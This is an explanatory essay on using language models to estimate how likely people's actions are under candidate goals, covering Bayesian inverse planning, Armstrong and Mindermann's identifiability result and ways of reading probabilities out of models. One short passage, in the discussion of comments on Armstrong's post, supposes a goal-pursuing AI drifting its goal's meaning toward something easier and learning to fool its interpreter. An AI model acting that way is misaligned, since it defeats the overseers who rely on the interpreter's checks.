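# Language models as likelihood models for inferring human goals and preferences

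## Why inferring a goal needs a model of how people act

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do or say. People do this all day without noticing. When a colleague picks up an umbrella, we infer that she is going outside and wants to stay dry. Machines need the same ability, because a household robot has to guess which object its owner is looking for, and a recommender system has to guess which posts a reader actually values. Cognitive scientists study the problem as part of "theory of mind", the human capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and goals to others. In AI, one long-standing version is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes demonstrations and tries to recover the reward function (the score over outcomes) behind them.

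An action alone does not reveal a person's goal, so a machine that infers goals also needs a behavior model, a rule that gives the probability of each action or utterance for a person with a given goal. Researchers have usually written that rule by hand. A newer idea is to use a large language model instead, because it has been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people do and why.

### One turn at a fork

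A woman walks up to a fork in the road. There is a coffee shop to the left and a tea shop to the right, and she turns left. Most onlookers would guess that she wants coffee. Bayes' rule makes their reasoning explicit:

P(goal | behavior) = P(behavior | goal) × P(goal) / P(behavior)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability that the observer gives each goal before seeing anything. P(behavior | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that she would turn left if she had that goal. P(goal | behavior) is the posterior, the probability of the goal once the observer has seen the turn. The denominator only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

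The likelihood comes from a forward model, which predicts behavior from goals. Goal inference is inverse modeling, which reasons from behavior back to goals, and it requires a forward model first. When the forward model treats actions as steps of a plan, researchers call the inference inverse planning.

By far the most common hand-written likelihood is noisy rationality, also known as the Boltzmann model:

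P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action for that goal) / the sum of the same expression over all available actions

A person is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes, and the rationality parameter β sets how often. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use this formula. They justify it as the description that assumes the least (the maximum-entropy distribution) about someone whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option.

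Now give the walker equal priors for coffee and tea, and let the turn towards the drink she wants be worth 1 more to her than the other turn. The answer depends on what the observer assumes about her:

| Behavior model | P(left, if she wants coffee) | P(left, if she wants tea) | Posterior for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality, β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Noisy rationality, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
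| Random choice, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 2, but she has mixed up the two shops | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

She made the same turn in every row. An observer who thinks she is fairly reliable is 88% sure she wants coffee, one who thinks she is erratic has learned little, and one who thinks she has the map backwards concludes that she wants tea. The conclusion also depends on the prior. If four in five passers-by want tea, a single left turn raises the probability of coffee to 0.65 at β = 2 but only to 0.29 at β = 0.5, so the two observers disagree about which drink she more likely wants.

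More data of the same kind will not settle this. Suppose she makes a new choice the next day and turns left again. With β = 2, the posterior for coffee rises to 98%, while for the observer who thinks she has mixed up the shops, it falls to 2%. Both observers become more confident in opposite conclusions. This is an instance of a general result that nobody can deduce goals from behavior alone. Stuart Armstrong's proposal that language models supply the missing assumptions starts from that result.

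### Where hand-written models fall short

Noisy rationality allows for mistakes but assumes that people make worse ones less often. But people often err in a consistent direction. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured how this affects inference by simulating people, because the true goals of real people aren't known. It gave the simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, then compared an observer that knew the bias with one that assumed noisy rationality. The second observer sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted agent heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. The observer that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

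Biased behaviour can still reveal a person's goals, sometimes better than unbiased behaviour does. In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not she likes speed, whereas a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake. An observer who knows about the short-sightedness therefore learns more from the short-sighted driver. In many of the small simulated problems, assuming the right type of bias was enough, even if its assumed strength was wrong.

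Theoretical results point the same way but are more worrying. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the behavior model can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and gives conditions under which the reward error stays proportional to the model error. Noisy rationality is at least a better default than perfect rationality. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it tolerates many kinds of mismatch with the real person, while perfect rationality tolerates none. But none of the standard models the paper analyzes tolerates a wrong assumption about how heavily the person discounts the future.

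One fix is to fit β to each person, which helps when the person really is noisy in the way the model assumes. It helps less reliably with systematic biases, because a single number can't represent a bias such as over-optimism. In the simulations of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), a fitted β did about as well as a default of 1 when the simulated person was over-optimistic.

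The other solution is to include the biases in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. An observer who assumed the person was noisily rational would conclude that they were happy smoking. The paper's behavior model adds false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight immediate rewards. A person who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both dates were a month away. The model also distinguishes "Naive" agents, who do not foresee their own temptation, from "Sophisticated" ones, who foresee it and take a detour to avoid it. The program infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one test, an agent ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, taking a long route to reach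 the cafe. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe, while a version without discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% chose the cafe. That is within sampling error of an even split, so it is better evidence that people find the case ambiguous than that the program's answer is right.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which assumes people plan only so far ahead before acting. It can therefore infer a goal even from a plan that fails. These models are progress, but each covers only the flaws its designers thought of. Chan and colleagues remark that people show a mixture of irrationalities, some of them still undiscovered.

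Someone also has to list the possible goals. The example of the fork allowed only coffee and tea, but a real pedestrian might be meeting a friend, looking for a toilet or avoiding someone at the tea shop. If the true goal is missing from the list, Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability among the wrong ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledged that they had considered only finite sets of goals, when the goals that people pursue are "easily infinite". *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) studies this open-ended setting.

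Speech is harder still to model. A left turn has a value because it brings the walker closer to something, but the sentence "Do not go over the water" has no obvious reward. Jeon and colleagues handle this by adding the set of things the speaker could have said instead and a "grounding" that maps each sentence to the robot behavior it permits. The alternatives matter because a robot that stands still forever obeys an order not to go over the water but misunderstands the speaker, who would have told it to stand still if they had wanted that. A designer can write all this down for a gridworld (a small map of squares) with a dozen permitted instructions, but nobody has a list of everything a person might have said in ordinary conversation.

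### What a language model can do here

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. After "She wanted coffee, and the coffee shop was on the left, so at the fork she turned", a decent model gives "left" a much higher probability than "right". It learned to do this from patterns in its training text, which is full of people doing things for reasons, without anyone programming a value function for coffee. Multiplying the probabilities of successive pieces gives the probability of a whole sentence, though researchers also have other ways of getting probabilities from a language model.

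A language model can do three jobs in goal inference. It can propose the candidate goals, perhaps with a prior over them. It can supply the likelihood. Or it can be asked directly what the person wants, without the explicit calculation. One system may combine several of these jobs, and how to interpret its results depends on which ones the language model did.

A language model can propose candidate goals when no list of them exists. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoToM* that conventional inverse planning assumes a designer has defined the possible goals and beliefs by hand. In their system, a language model suggests a small set of candidates that fit the situation and the question, then estimates the probabilities that link those candidates to what the person did.

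When a language model serves as the likelihood model, it replaces the assumption of noisy rationality. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the formula for inverse planning but uses a language model's likelihoods to approximate the probability of each action given a goal and a belief.

Asking a language model directly what someone wants can work less well than using it to estimate how likely the person's actions would be under each possible goal. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) compared these approaches on a task with three restaurants. A simulated diner starts in sight of the Chinese restaurant, walks on until the Japanese one comes into view, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The sensible interpretation is that the diner likes Japanese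 food best and Chinese second. GPT-4o wrote 20 candidate descriptions of the diner's tastes, and every method started with equal priors over them. The sensible interpretation received 48.4% of the posterior when GPT-4o supplied likelihoods for a Bayesian update, but only 1.2% when GPT-4o was asked for the posterior directly, and 11.9% when it was also told to reason step by step.

The advantage held across seven language models and ten different walks, this time with a fixed set of hypotheses. When the language model supplied the likelihoods and ordinary arithmetic applied Bayes' rule, the answers correlated with those of an ideal observer for all seven models (0.94 for GPT-4o). Direct questions produced no significant correlation for any model tested. But the ideal observer was a hand-written model, which assumed that the diner takes the shortest route to a favorite restaurant and moves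 at random 1% of the time. So the experiment shows that a language model can reproduce a simple rational likelihood, but it doesn't show whether the model's likelihoods fit real diners.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, also found that inverse planning did better than asking a language model directly, this time at matching human judgments. Participants read about a game-show contestant and rated which trophy she was after. GPT-4's direct answers correlated with their ratings at 0.658, and inverse planning at 0.927. In one scenario, the contestant walks four steps south, passing a silver trophy at three steps and heading towards a bronze one at five. People chose bronze, while GPT-4 leaned towards silver. But the language model in NIPE only translated English into code, and the likelihood came from a plain noisy-rationality model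 with a parameter β. The result therefore supports doing the inference explicitly, but it isn't evidence about whether a language model makes a good behavior model. Both comparisons also used language models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well do better when asked directly.

A second experiment by Gelpí and colleagues comes closer to showing why language-model likelihoods are useful. A simulated office worker who liked Thai and Indian food chose a meal on four occasions, and on three of them illness or a lack of options led her to eat something else. Inference with likelihoods from GPT-4o assigned a 37% probability to a preference for Thai and Indian food. Direct questioning assigned 5% to that preference and 62% to a preference for plain or comfort food. Using GPT-4o also meant that nobody had to write a formula by hand for what someone who likes Thai food orders when she is ill,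 which few people would want to do. However, the office worker was simulated by another language model, so the two models may simply encode similar assumptions about how people eat.

That shared picture creates a new risk. A behavior model inside a language model is harder to dispute than a hand-written β, because its assumptions aren't written out for readers to inspect. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the hypotheses and actions it generates may be stereotypes, and that an orderly Bayesian calculation can then make them look more "rational" than they are.

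## Armstrong's proposal that language models supply the missing assumptions

The observers at the fork reached opposite conclusions because they started with different behavior models. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a machine can't avoid choosing a behavior model by learning it from the person's behavior along with the goal. They assume the machine has full knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, which is far more than it would ever have in practice. Even then, with nothing left to observe, it can't tell what she wants.

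### Any behavior fits any goal

The paper models a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) equals the policy they follow. The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy is enough.

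Suppose the woman at the fork turns left, towards the coffee shop, every time. These pairs all predict that perfectly:

| Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner | Where a helper should take her |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Picks the action with the highest reward | Coffee shop |
| −1 | +1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Tea shop |
| 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the rewards are | Either |

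The top row describes a perfect maximizer of R, and the row below it a perfect minimizer of −R. The same construction works for any person, however complicated. Let −p be the planner that maps each reward function to the behavior p produces for its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so negating both the planner and the reward in any correct explanation gives another that fits the behavior equally well.

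A helper that believes the wrong one of these two rows loses 2 points, the most it can lose here. If it tosses a coin instead, it loses 1 point on average, whichever row is true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general bound of this kind. Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

In Bayes' rule, the likelihood of a policy given R is an average over planners, weighted by how probable each planner is. The likelihood is undefined without those weights. The assumption of noisy rationality sets them by putting all the weight on one kind of planner.

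When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, which is the Occam's razor of the title. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. Negating both halves adds only a few symbols, so a pair and its mirror image have programs of nearly the same length. For example, "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" are equally short instructions. A preference for short programs might slightly favour one of the two pairs, but there is no reason to expect it to be the right one.

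The paper also claims that the split people would find reasonable is much more complex than trivial ones like the bottom row of the table. This claim has weaker support, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable split is complicated because it has to include the size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the shift is larger for chocolate than for wine. But human behavior is complicated too, and the reasonable split could still be the shortest way to generate it. The mirror-image problem would remain even if the conjecture were false.

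People nonetheless judge each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and nobody can deduce them from observation alone.

### Kasparov and the daughter

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that the result matters much in practice. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said it was logically possible that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, wanted to lose every game he played but was so irrational that he kept finding the best move. His delight after a win would then be a failed attempt to look unhappy. Russell objects that this story makes the word "preference" meaningless. In his view, it makes no sense to say that a player who resigns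 whenever he could checkmate in one move wants to win, or that someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal secretly wants the coal.

Russell therefore assumes "minimal rationality", which means that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. An observer can start from the obvious cases and work towards the hard ones. The rule is sensible, but it is also a normative assumption, because the mirror-image Kasparov violates it and fits the record of the real Kasparov's games just as well. Russell said that he and Armstrong probably differ mostly in emphasis.

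Armstrong answered around the start of 2023 in a short post, *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*. He describes Russell's example as a game that Kasparov won in 1997 against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Armstrong agrees that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. But Armstrong has played chess against his young daughter while trying to lose without making it obvious, and has sometimes won because she missed the opening he had left her. So a person who plays below his best and wins may still have wanted to lose.

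Minimal rationality doesn't help much here, since both games could consist of slightly weak moves with no obvious choice among them. Applying the rule also requires knowing what the options mean to the player. Armstrong imagines Kasparov playing for $700,000 in one game and for 700,000 Monopoly dollars in another. Both are colored paper, so a machine would need more information to tell that they differ in value.

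He then put two cases to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In one prompt, Kasparov played Deep Blue for a $700,000 prize and moved his queen to d3, when d4 would have been better. Armstrong asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win the match. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, and mentioned his passion for chess, the money and the prestige. In the other prompt, Kasparov made the same weak move against his young daughter, "who he was trying to encourage to play chess". GPT-3 answered that it was hard to be certain, but that he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

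These are anecdotes from an early model, and the prompt about the daughter gives away much of the answer. They also don't show whether GPT-3 had a good behavior model, because context can enter Bayes' rule through the prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kasparov makes a weak move 10% of the time when he wants to win and 60% of the time when he doesn't. If the observer starts out 99% sure that he wants to beat Deep Blue, one weak move lowers that only to 94%. If the observer starts out giving a 30% chance that he wants to beat his daughter, the same move lowers it to 7%. The likelihoods are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the observer's prior beliefs about prize matches and fathers.

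### Borrowing assumptions from text

Armstrong argues that human writing is full of people describing what others did and why, so a model trained on it has learned their normative assumptions and can apply them to new cases. He doesn't claim to have refuted the theorem.

But writing is also behavior, so the theorem applies to it too. A mirror-image planner could make people write the opposite of what they want. A language model can learn from text what people would say about someone's motives, which is an ordinary prediction problem. A designer makes the normative assumption by treating that prediction as the truth about the person's goal. This assumption is reasonable, and people make it about each other, but the text can't prove it.

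Armstrong attaches two caveats. The first is symbol grounding, the problem of making words refer to the right things in the world. A machine could write sensibly about "human flourishing" without meaning what people mean by it. The 2017 paper illustrates the problem with a poker game in which Alice calls a bet with a very strong hand. She may want money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a program, reading her code might show which explanation is right, but only if a variable named after Bob actually tracked him.

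One commenter on the post didn't expect grounding to be much of an obstacle for capable models, because patterns in text reflect the world. For example, "dogs are mammals" is a more common phrase than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Someone pointed out in reply that representing the world accurately isn't enough, because a system that pursues a goal stated in words can succeed more easily if the words come to mean something easier to achieve. Keeping the interpreter separate from the system that pursues the goal prevents this, but that system might still learn to fool the interpreter.

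Armstrong's other caveat is about extrapolation. Nobody has a definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers all future situations, and a machine would have to extend those concepts roughly as people would. Past text offers less guidance as situations become stranger.

### Asking for the goal or inverting the model

Armstrong described some behavior to the language model and asked it for the goal. A commenter proposed instead using the model to predict behavior from goals. The machine would observe what a person does, work out which goals would have led the model to predict that behavior, and train a new system to pursue those goals better than the person can.

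The commenter argued that sentences of the form "she did X, so she must want Y" are rare in training text, and that they are often wrong or incomplete because goals are hard to put into words. Behavior is easier to describe, so a model should have learned more about it. Inversion later did better in the restaurant experiment by Gelpí and colleagues, at least with the models of its time.

The commenter also listed difficulties:

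- A language model needs the goal as text, while the system trained to pursue it needs a function that returns a score.
- A person's true reward function is probably too complex to resemble anything in the training text, so the model would have to generalize a long way.
- It isn't clear how to invert a language model in practice.
- Several goals may explain the same behavior.

When there are only a few candidate goals, the machine can do the inversion with Bayes' rule by scoring the behavior under each one. Longer lists take more computation, and *MindZero* (2026) describes the explicit calculation as potentially intractable in real settings, where the hypotheses are unlimited and each likelihood requires planning. Its method trains a multimodal language model to output likely goals and their posterior probabilities directly. The commenter suggested collecting more varied behavior to distinguish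 between goals that explain the same behavior. That can work only once the language model has fixed how goals lead to actions, because otherwise the theorem applies again.

Better engineering may not fix the mismatch between text and score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that a reward function can represent human preferences, partly because people construct preferences as they go and hold values that can't be traded off on one scale. If so, a verbal description of what someone wants may be more accurate than the number a planner needs.

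Inversion also depends on people's explanations of behavior, because a language model learned what someone who "wants to win" does from texts whose writers had already attributed that wish to somebody. In ordinary writing, people who want to win try to play well, and this pattern allows the model to distinguish R from −R.

### Explanations, actions and hidden assumptions

A language model may have learned how people explain one another better than how they act. This hardly matters for choosing between a goal and its opposite, because Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable split as one compatible with human judgments about rationality. Solving their problem therefore requires a good model of those judgments.

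This matters a great deal for the likelihood. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, but people don't explain their purchases that way. A model that had learned only from explanations would attribute a high offer for a bottle of wine to a love of wine, and overestimate how much the buyer values it. Experiments with gambles suggest that language models, like people, overestimate how rational others are.

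Human judgments also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, and other work in which hearing an argument changed people's minds about which choice was rational. So people don't share a single set of assumptions that a model could either have or lack.

There is now better evidence than two chess prompts that language models learn something about what people want. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is easier than it sounds, because always guessing the majority choice can achieve it. If 70% of people prefer one life, that guess is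 right 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time. The result is useful for a prior over goals because it concerns which lives people prefer, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict what people with a given goal will do.

Whether it is better to hold an assumption in a model's weights or to write it down depends on the task. Researchers can analyze a written assumption. For example, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far a person may depart from each standard behavior model before the inferred reward goes wrong. Nobody can derive such conditions for an assumption held in a model's weights, such as GPT-3's representation of a father playing chess.

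The assumptions in the weights can also change without anyone deciding to change them. A commenter on Armstrong's post got the same sensible answers from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, but mostly unhelpful ones from the original model. So the useful behavior may depend a lot on the people who rated answers and the instructions they received. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that developers rarely state what normative role such ratings play. Raters might, for example, be standing in for the company's own judgment or providing independent evidence about moral or social facts.

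A written rule is therefore safer for a narrow task with a few possible goals. But no adequate rule exists for most of ordinary life, and a language model can at least distinguish a prize match from a game with a child, even though its assumptions are obscure. Inversion makes those assumptions somewhat easier to check than direct questioning does, because the model has to give a separate probability for the behavior under each candidate goal. A person can review each probability and object to an absurd one, but finding a consistent bias takes systematic tests, such as trials on artificial agents whose goals are known.

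## Reading a probability out of a language model

Inverting a language model requires the probability of the person's behavior under each candidate goal. Most behavior takes many tokens (words or parts of words) to describe, and many commercial providers no longer reveal the probability of each token. Researchers therefore use several methods, called readouts, to get a probability from a model, and the same model can give different answers depending on the readout.

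### Four readouts

Suppose the woman at the fork stops and asks a passer-by, "Any good cafés?" An observer needs the probability that she would ask this if she wanted coffee, and the probability that she would ask it if she wanted tea.

The most literal method multiplies token probabilities. The observer writes a context such as "A woman in the street wants coffee. She asks a passer-by:", adds the woman's exact words and runs the model once. At each position, the model produces a distribution over the next token, and the observer looks up the probability of the token the woman used. The product of these probabilities is the probability of her whole question given the context. The observer then replaces "coffee" with "tea" in the context and repeats the calculation.

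Another method turns the behavior into a multiple-choice question. The prompt describes the woman and her goal, lists a few things she might do as A, B and C, and stops where the answer letter belongs. A single run gives the probability of each letter. Some probability goes to other tokens, so the observer divides each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses this method to study how models choose between investments.

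The observer can also run the model many times and count how often each behavior appears. The samples depend on a setting called temperature, written τ:

P(token) = exp(score of the token / τ) / the sum of the same expression over all tokens

At temperature τ = 1, samples follow the model's own distribution, and lower values favor the most likely tokens. Temperature sampling uses the same formula as noisy rationality, with 1/τ in place of β. But τ only sets how random the sampling is, and the model's token scores don't have to correspond to anything a person values. Estimating probabilities by counting samples works poorly for rare behavior. If a behavior has a probability of 1% under some goal, 100 runs will miss it 37% of the time, and the resulting estimate of zero rules out that goal. Exact sentences almost never recur, so the observer has to count categories such as "asks about cafés".

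Finally, the observer can ask the model to state a probability. This works for anything the observer can describe, but the model generates the answer as text, so the stated number may not match its token probabilities.

| Readout | What the observer needs from the model |
|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | Probabilities for a text that the observer supplies |
| Answer labels | Probabilities for the next token, or at least for the likeliest candidates |
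| Counting samples | Ordinary text output, many times |
| Stated number | Ordinary text output, once |

### Which models still return token probabilities

All four readouts work on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Commercial models support fewer of them. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, noted that two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped returning the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its last models that still provided them.

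Google, by contrast, briefly offered log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities). *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Gemini would return them for the token it chose and the top alternatives. That is enough to score answer labels but not what a person said, because her next word may not be among the top alternatives. Users later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug. The reply was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

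A user reports in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, have not returned log-probabilities since o1-preview in 2024. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating the same for the GPT-5 series, although GPT-5.1 did return some log-probabilities. The evidence on GPT-6 is less direct, because OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, listed GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 but warned only that parameter support can differ for newer reasoning models.

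A designer who wants token probabilities should plan to use an open-weight model. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of open-weight models directly, but for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google they had to estimate them from repeated choices.

### Scoring one sentence under two goals

Suppose the woman's question has three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Goal | "Any" | "good" | "cafés" | Whole question |
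|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coffee | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| B: tea | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

With equal priors, the posterior for coffee is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80. The word "good" makes no difference, because it is equally likely under both goals.

Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters here, so any error that multiplies both by the same factor cancels. If the model gives the spelling "cafés" a tenth of the correct probability under both goals, the likelihoods become 0.004 and 0.001 and the posterior is still 0.80. The effect of length also cancels, because although a 30-token sentence is very improbable under any goal, the observer compares the probability of the same sentence under each goal.

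Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Surface Form Competition*, using GPT-3 and a question about why a bar had closed. The answer "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16, while almost the same answer with "3:30" had about −20. They then reversed the question by scoring the same sentence about the bar closing after each answer, and its log-probability was about −12 both times. However, the largest GPT-3 was less accurate on the reversed questions (83.6%) than on the originals (85.2%), possibly because the originals were more natural English.

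Other errors do not cancel when goals are compared. An overconfident model in effect squares the likelihoods, which turns 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.0016 and 0.0001 and raises the posterior for coffee to 0.94. Length normalization, a common practice that averages the log-probabilities over the tokens, has the opposite effect. Here it would replace each likelihood with its cube root and lower the posterior to 0.61. The averaging helps when candidate answers differ in length, but every goal here is scored on the same question, so it corrects nothing and discards evidence.

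Words shared between the goal description and what the person says are harder to deal with. If the description of goal A reads "she wants to find a café", the word "cafés" becomes more likely partly because language models tend to repeat words from their context. This boost applies to only one goal, so it doesn't cancel when the goals are compared. An observer can reword the goal as "she wants an espresso" and see whether the posterior changes. But people who want coffee do say "coffee" more often, so removing every shared word would also remove some real evidence.

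An observer who scores related sentences separately can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the woman adds, "A coffee place, anything like that?" If the observer scores this sentence on its own and again finds a ratio of 4 to 1, the posterior rises to 0.94, although she has only rephrased her question. The observer can avoid this by keeping the earlier sentence in the context when scoring the new one. A good model will then treat some rephrasing as likely under either goal, so the new ratio will be closer to 1.

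### Comparing different actions under one goal

Errors from length and phrasing no longer cancel when the observer compares different actions for the same goal. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose among a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the sensible choice, but a language model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. They call this surface form competition, because different wordings of one idea have to share its probability. In another example, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "Canada" the higher probability when the correct answer is written "U.S. of A."

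A language model gives a low probability to a phrase that is rare everywhere, even when it is the right answer. One correction is to divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is". For the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while length normalization raised it to 77.2%. No single correction worked best on every test. These models are old, but any language model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer.

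*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the competition can't change the top answer if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to one action, 0.3 to another and 0.1 to wordings that aren't on the list. The first action stays on top wherever the missing 0.1 belongs, but the true ratio, which goal inference needs, could be anywhere from 0.6:0.4 to 0.7:0.3.

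Designers often normalize over the allowed actions, dividing each score by the total for the list. This gives proper probabilities but can change the inference. Suppose the list contains only "Any good cafés?" and "Any good tearooms?", and the tearoom question has a probability of 0.01 under either goal. The normalized likelihoods of the café question are 0.80 for coffee and 0.50 for tea, and the posterior for coffee drops from 0.80 to 0.62. That is correct if the woman had to pick one of the two. If she could have said anything, normalizing discards the evidence that someone who wants tea would probably have said something else.

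Answer labels such as A and B avoid the competition between wordings because they have no synonyms, but the order of the options matters. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect. However, moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. The strength of a preference was less stable than its direction, which is a problem for goal inference because likelihoods depend on strength. The study tested the models' own choices, though, and the results might differ for predictions about people.

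The usual way to correct for position effects is to average over option orders. If a model gives an action a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, averaging the log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) and converting back gives 0.71. This fully removes the effect of position if coming first always adds the same amount to an option's log-odds. It doesn't correct for the inferior third option, which distorts the comparison wherever it appears.

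### Asking the model for the probability

Hu and Levy compared the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens with the model's answers to questions about those probabilities. For example, they measured the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", then asked the model which word was most likely to come next. They tested six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families on four tasks. One task used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Measuring probabilities directly nearly always did at least as well as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the question became less like next-word prediction. In a small test in Chinese, however, asking did better on one task, with 80% accuracy compared with 60% for direct measurement.

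*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and Mahowald, 2025) reports a stricter test of 21 open models. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict a nearly identical model's. The models' answers showed no such advantage.

Neither study shows that token probabilities are better likelihoods than stated numbers. Holtzman and colleagues note that language models learn what people are likely to write, which differs from what is likely to happen. People seldom write down the most ordinary things they do, so a stated number could be closer to real behavior than a token probability, though only a comparison with people can settle that.

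Researchers can, however, check whether a model's stated numbers agree with each other. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England. The probability of rain plus the probability of cold without rain should equal the probability of rain or cold. The models' answers broke such rules in the same systematic way as people's. Larger models did better, but none was fully coherent.

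Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a model from psychology in which judgments shrink towards 0.5. Suppose the shrinkage turns a probability p into 0.8p + 0.1. Rain stays at 0.5, cold without rain moves from 0.2 to 0.26, and rain or cold moves from 0.7 to 0.66. The two parts now add up to 0.76, more than the 0.66 for rain or cold. In the café example, the same shrinkage would turn the likelihoods of 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.132 and 0.108, and the posterior for coffee would fall from 0.80 to 0.55. Shrinkage distorts small likelihoods the most, and any specific utterance has a small likelihood.

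Current models do much better, though unevenly. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability, which also gives the denominator of Bayes' rule:

P(behavior) = the sum over goals of P(goal) × P(behavior | goal)

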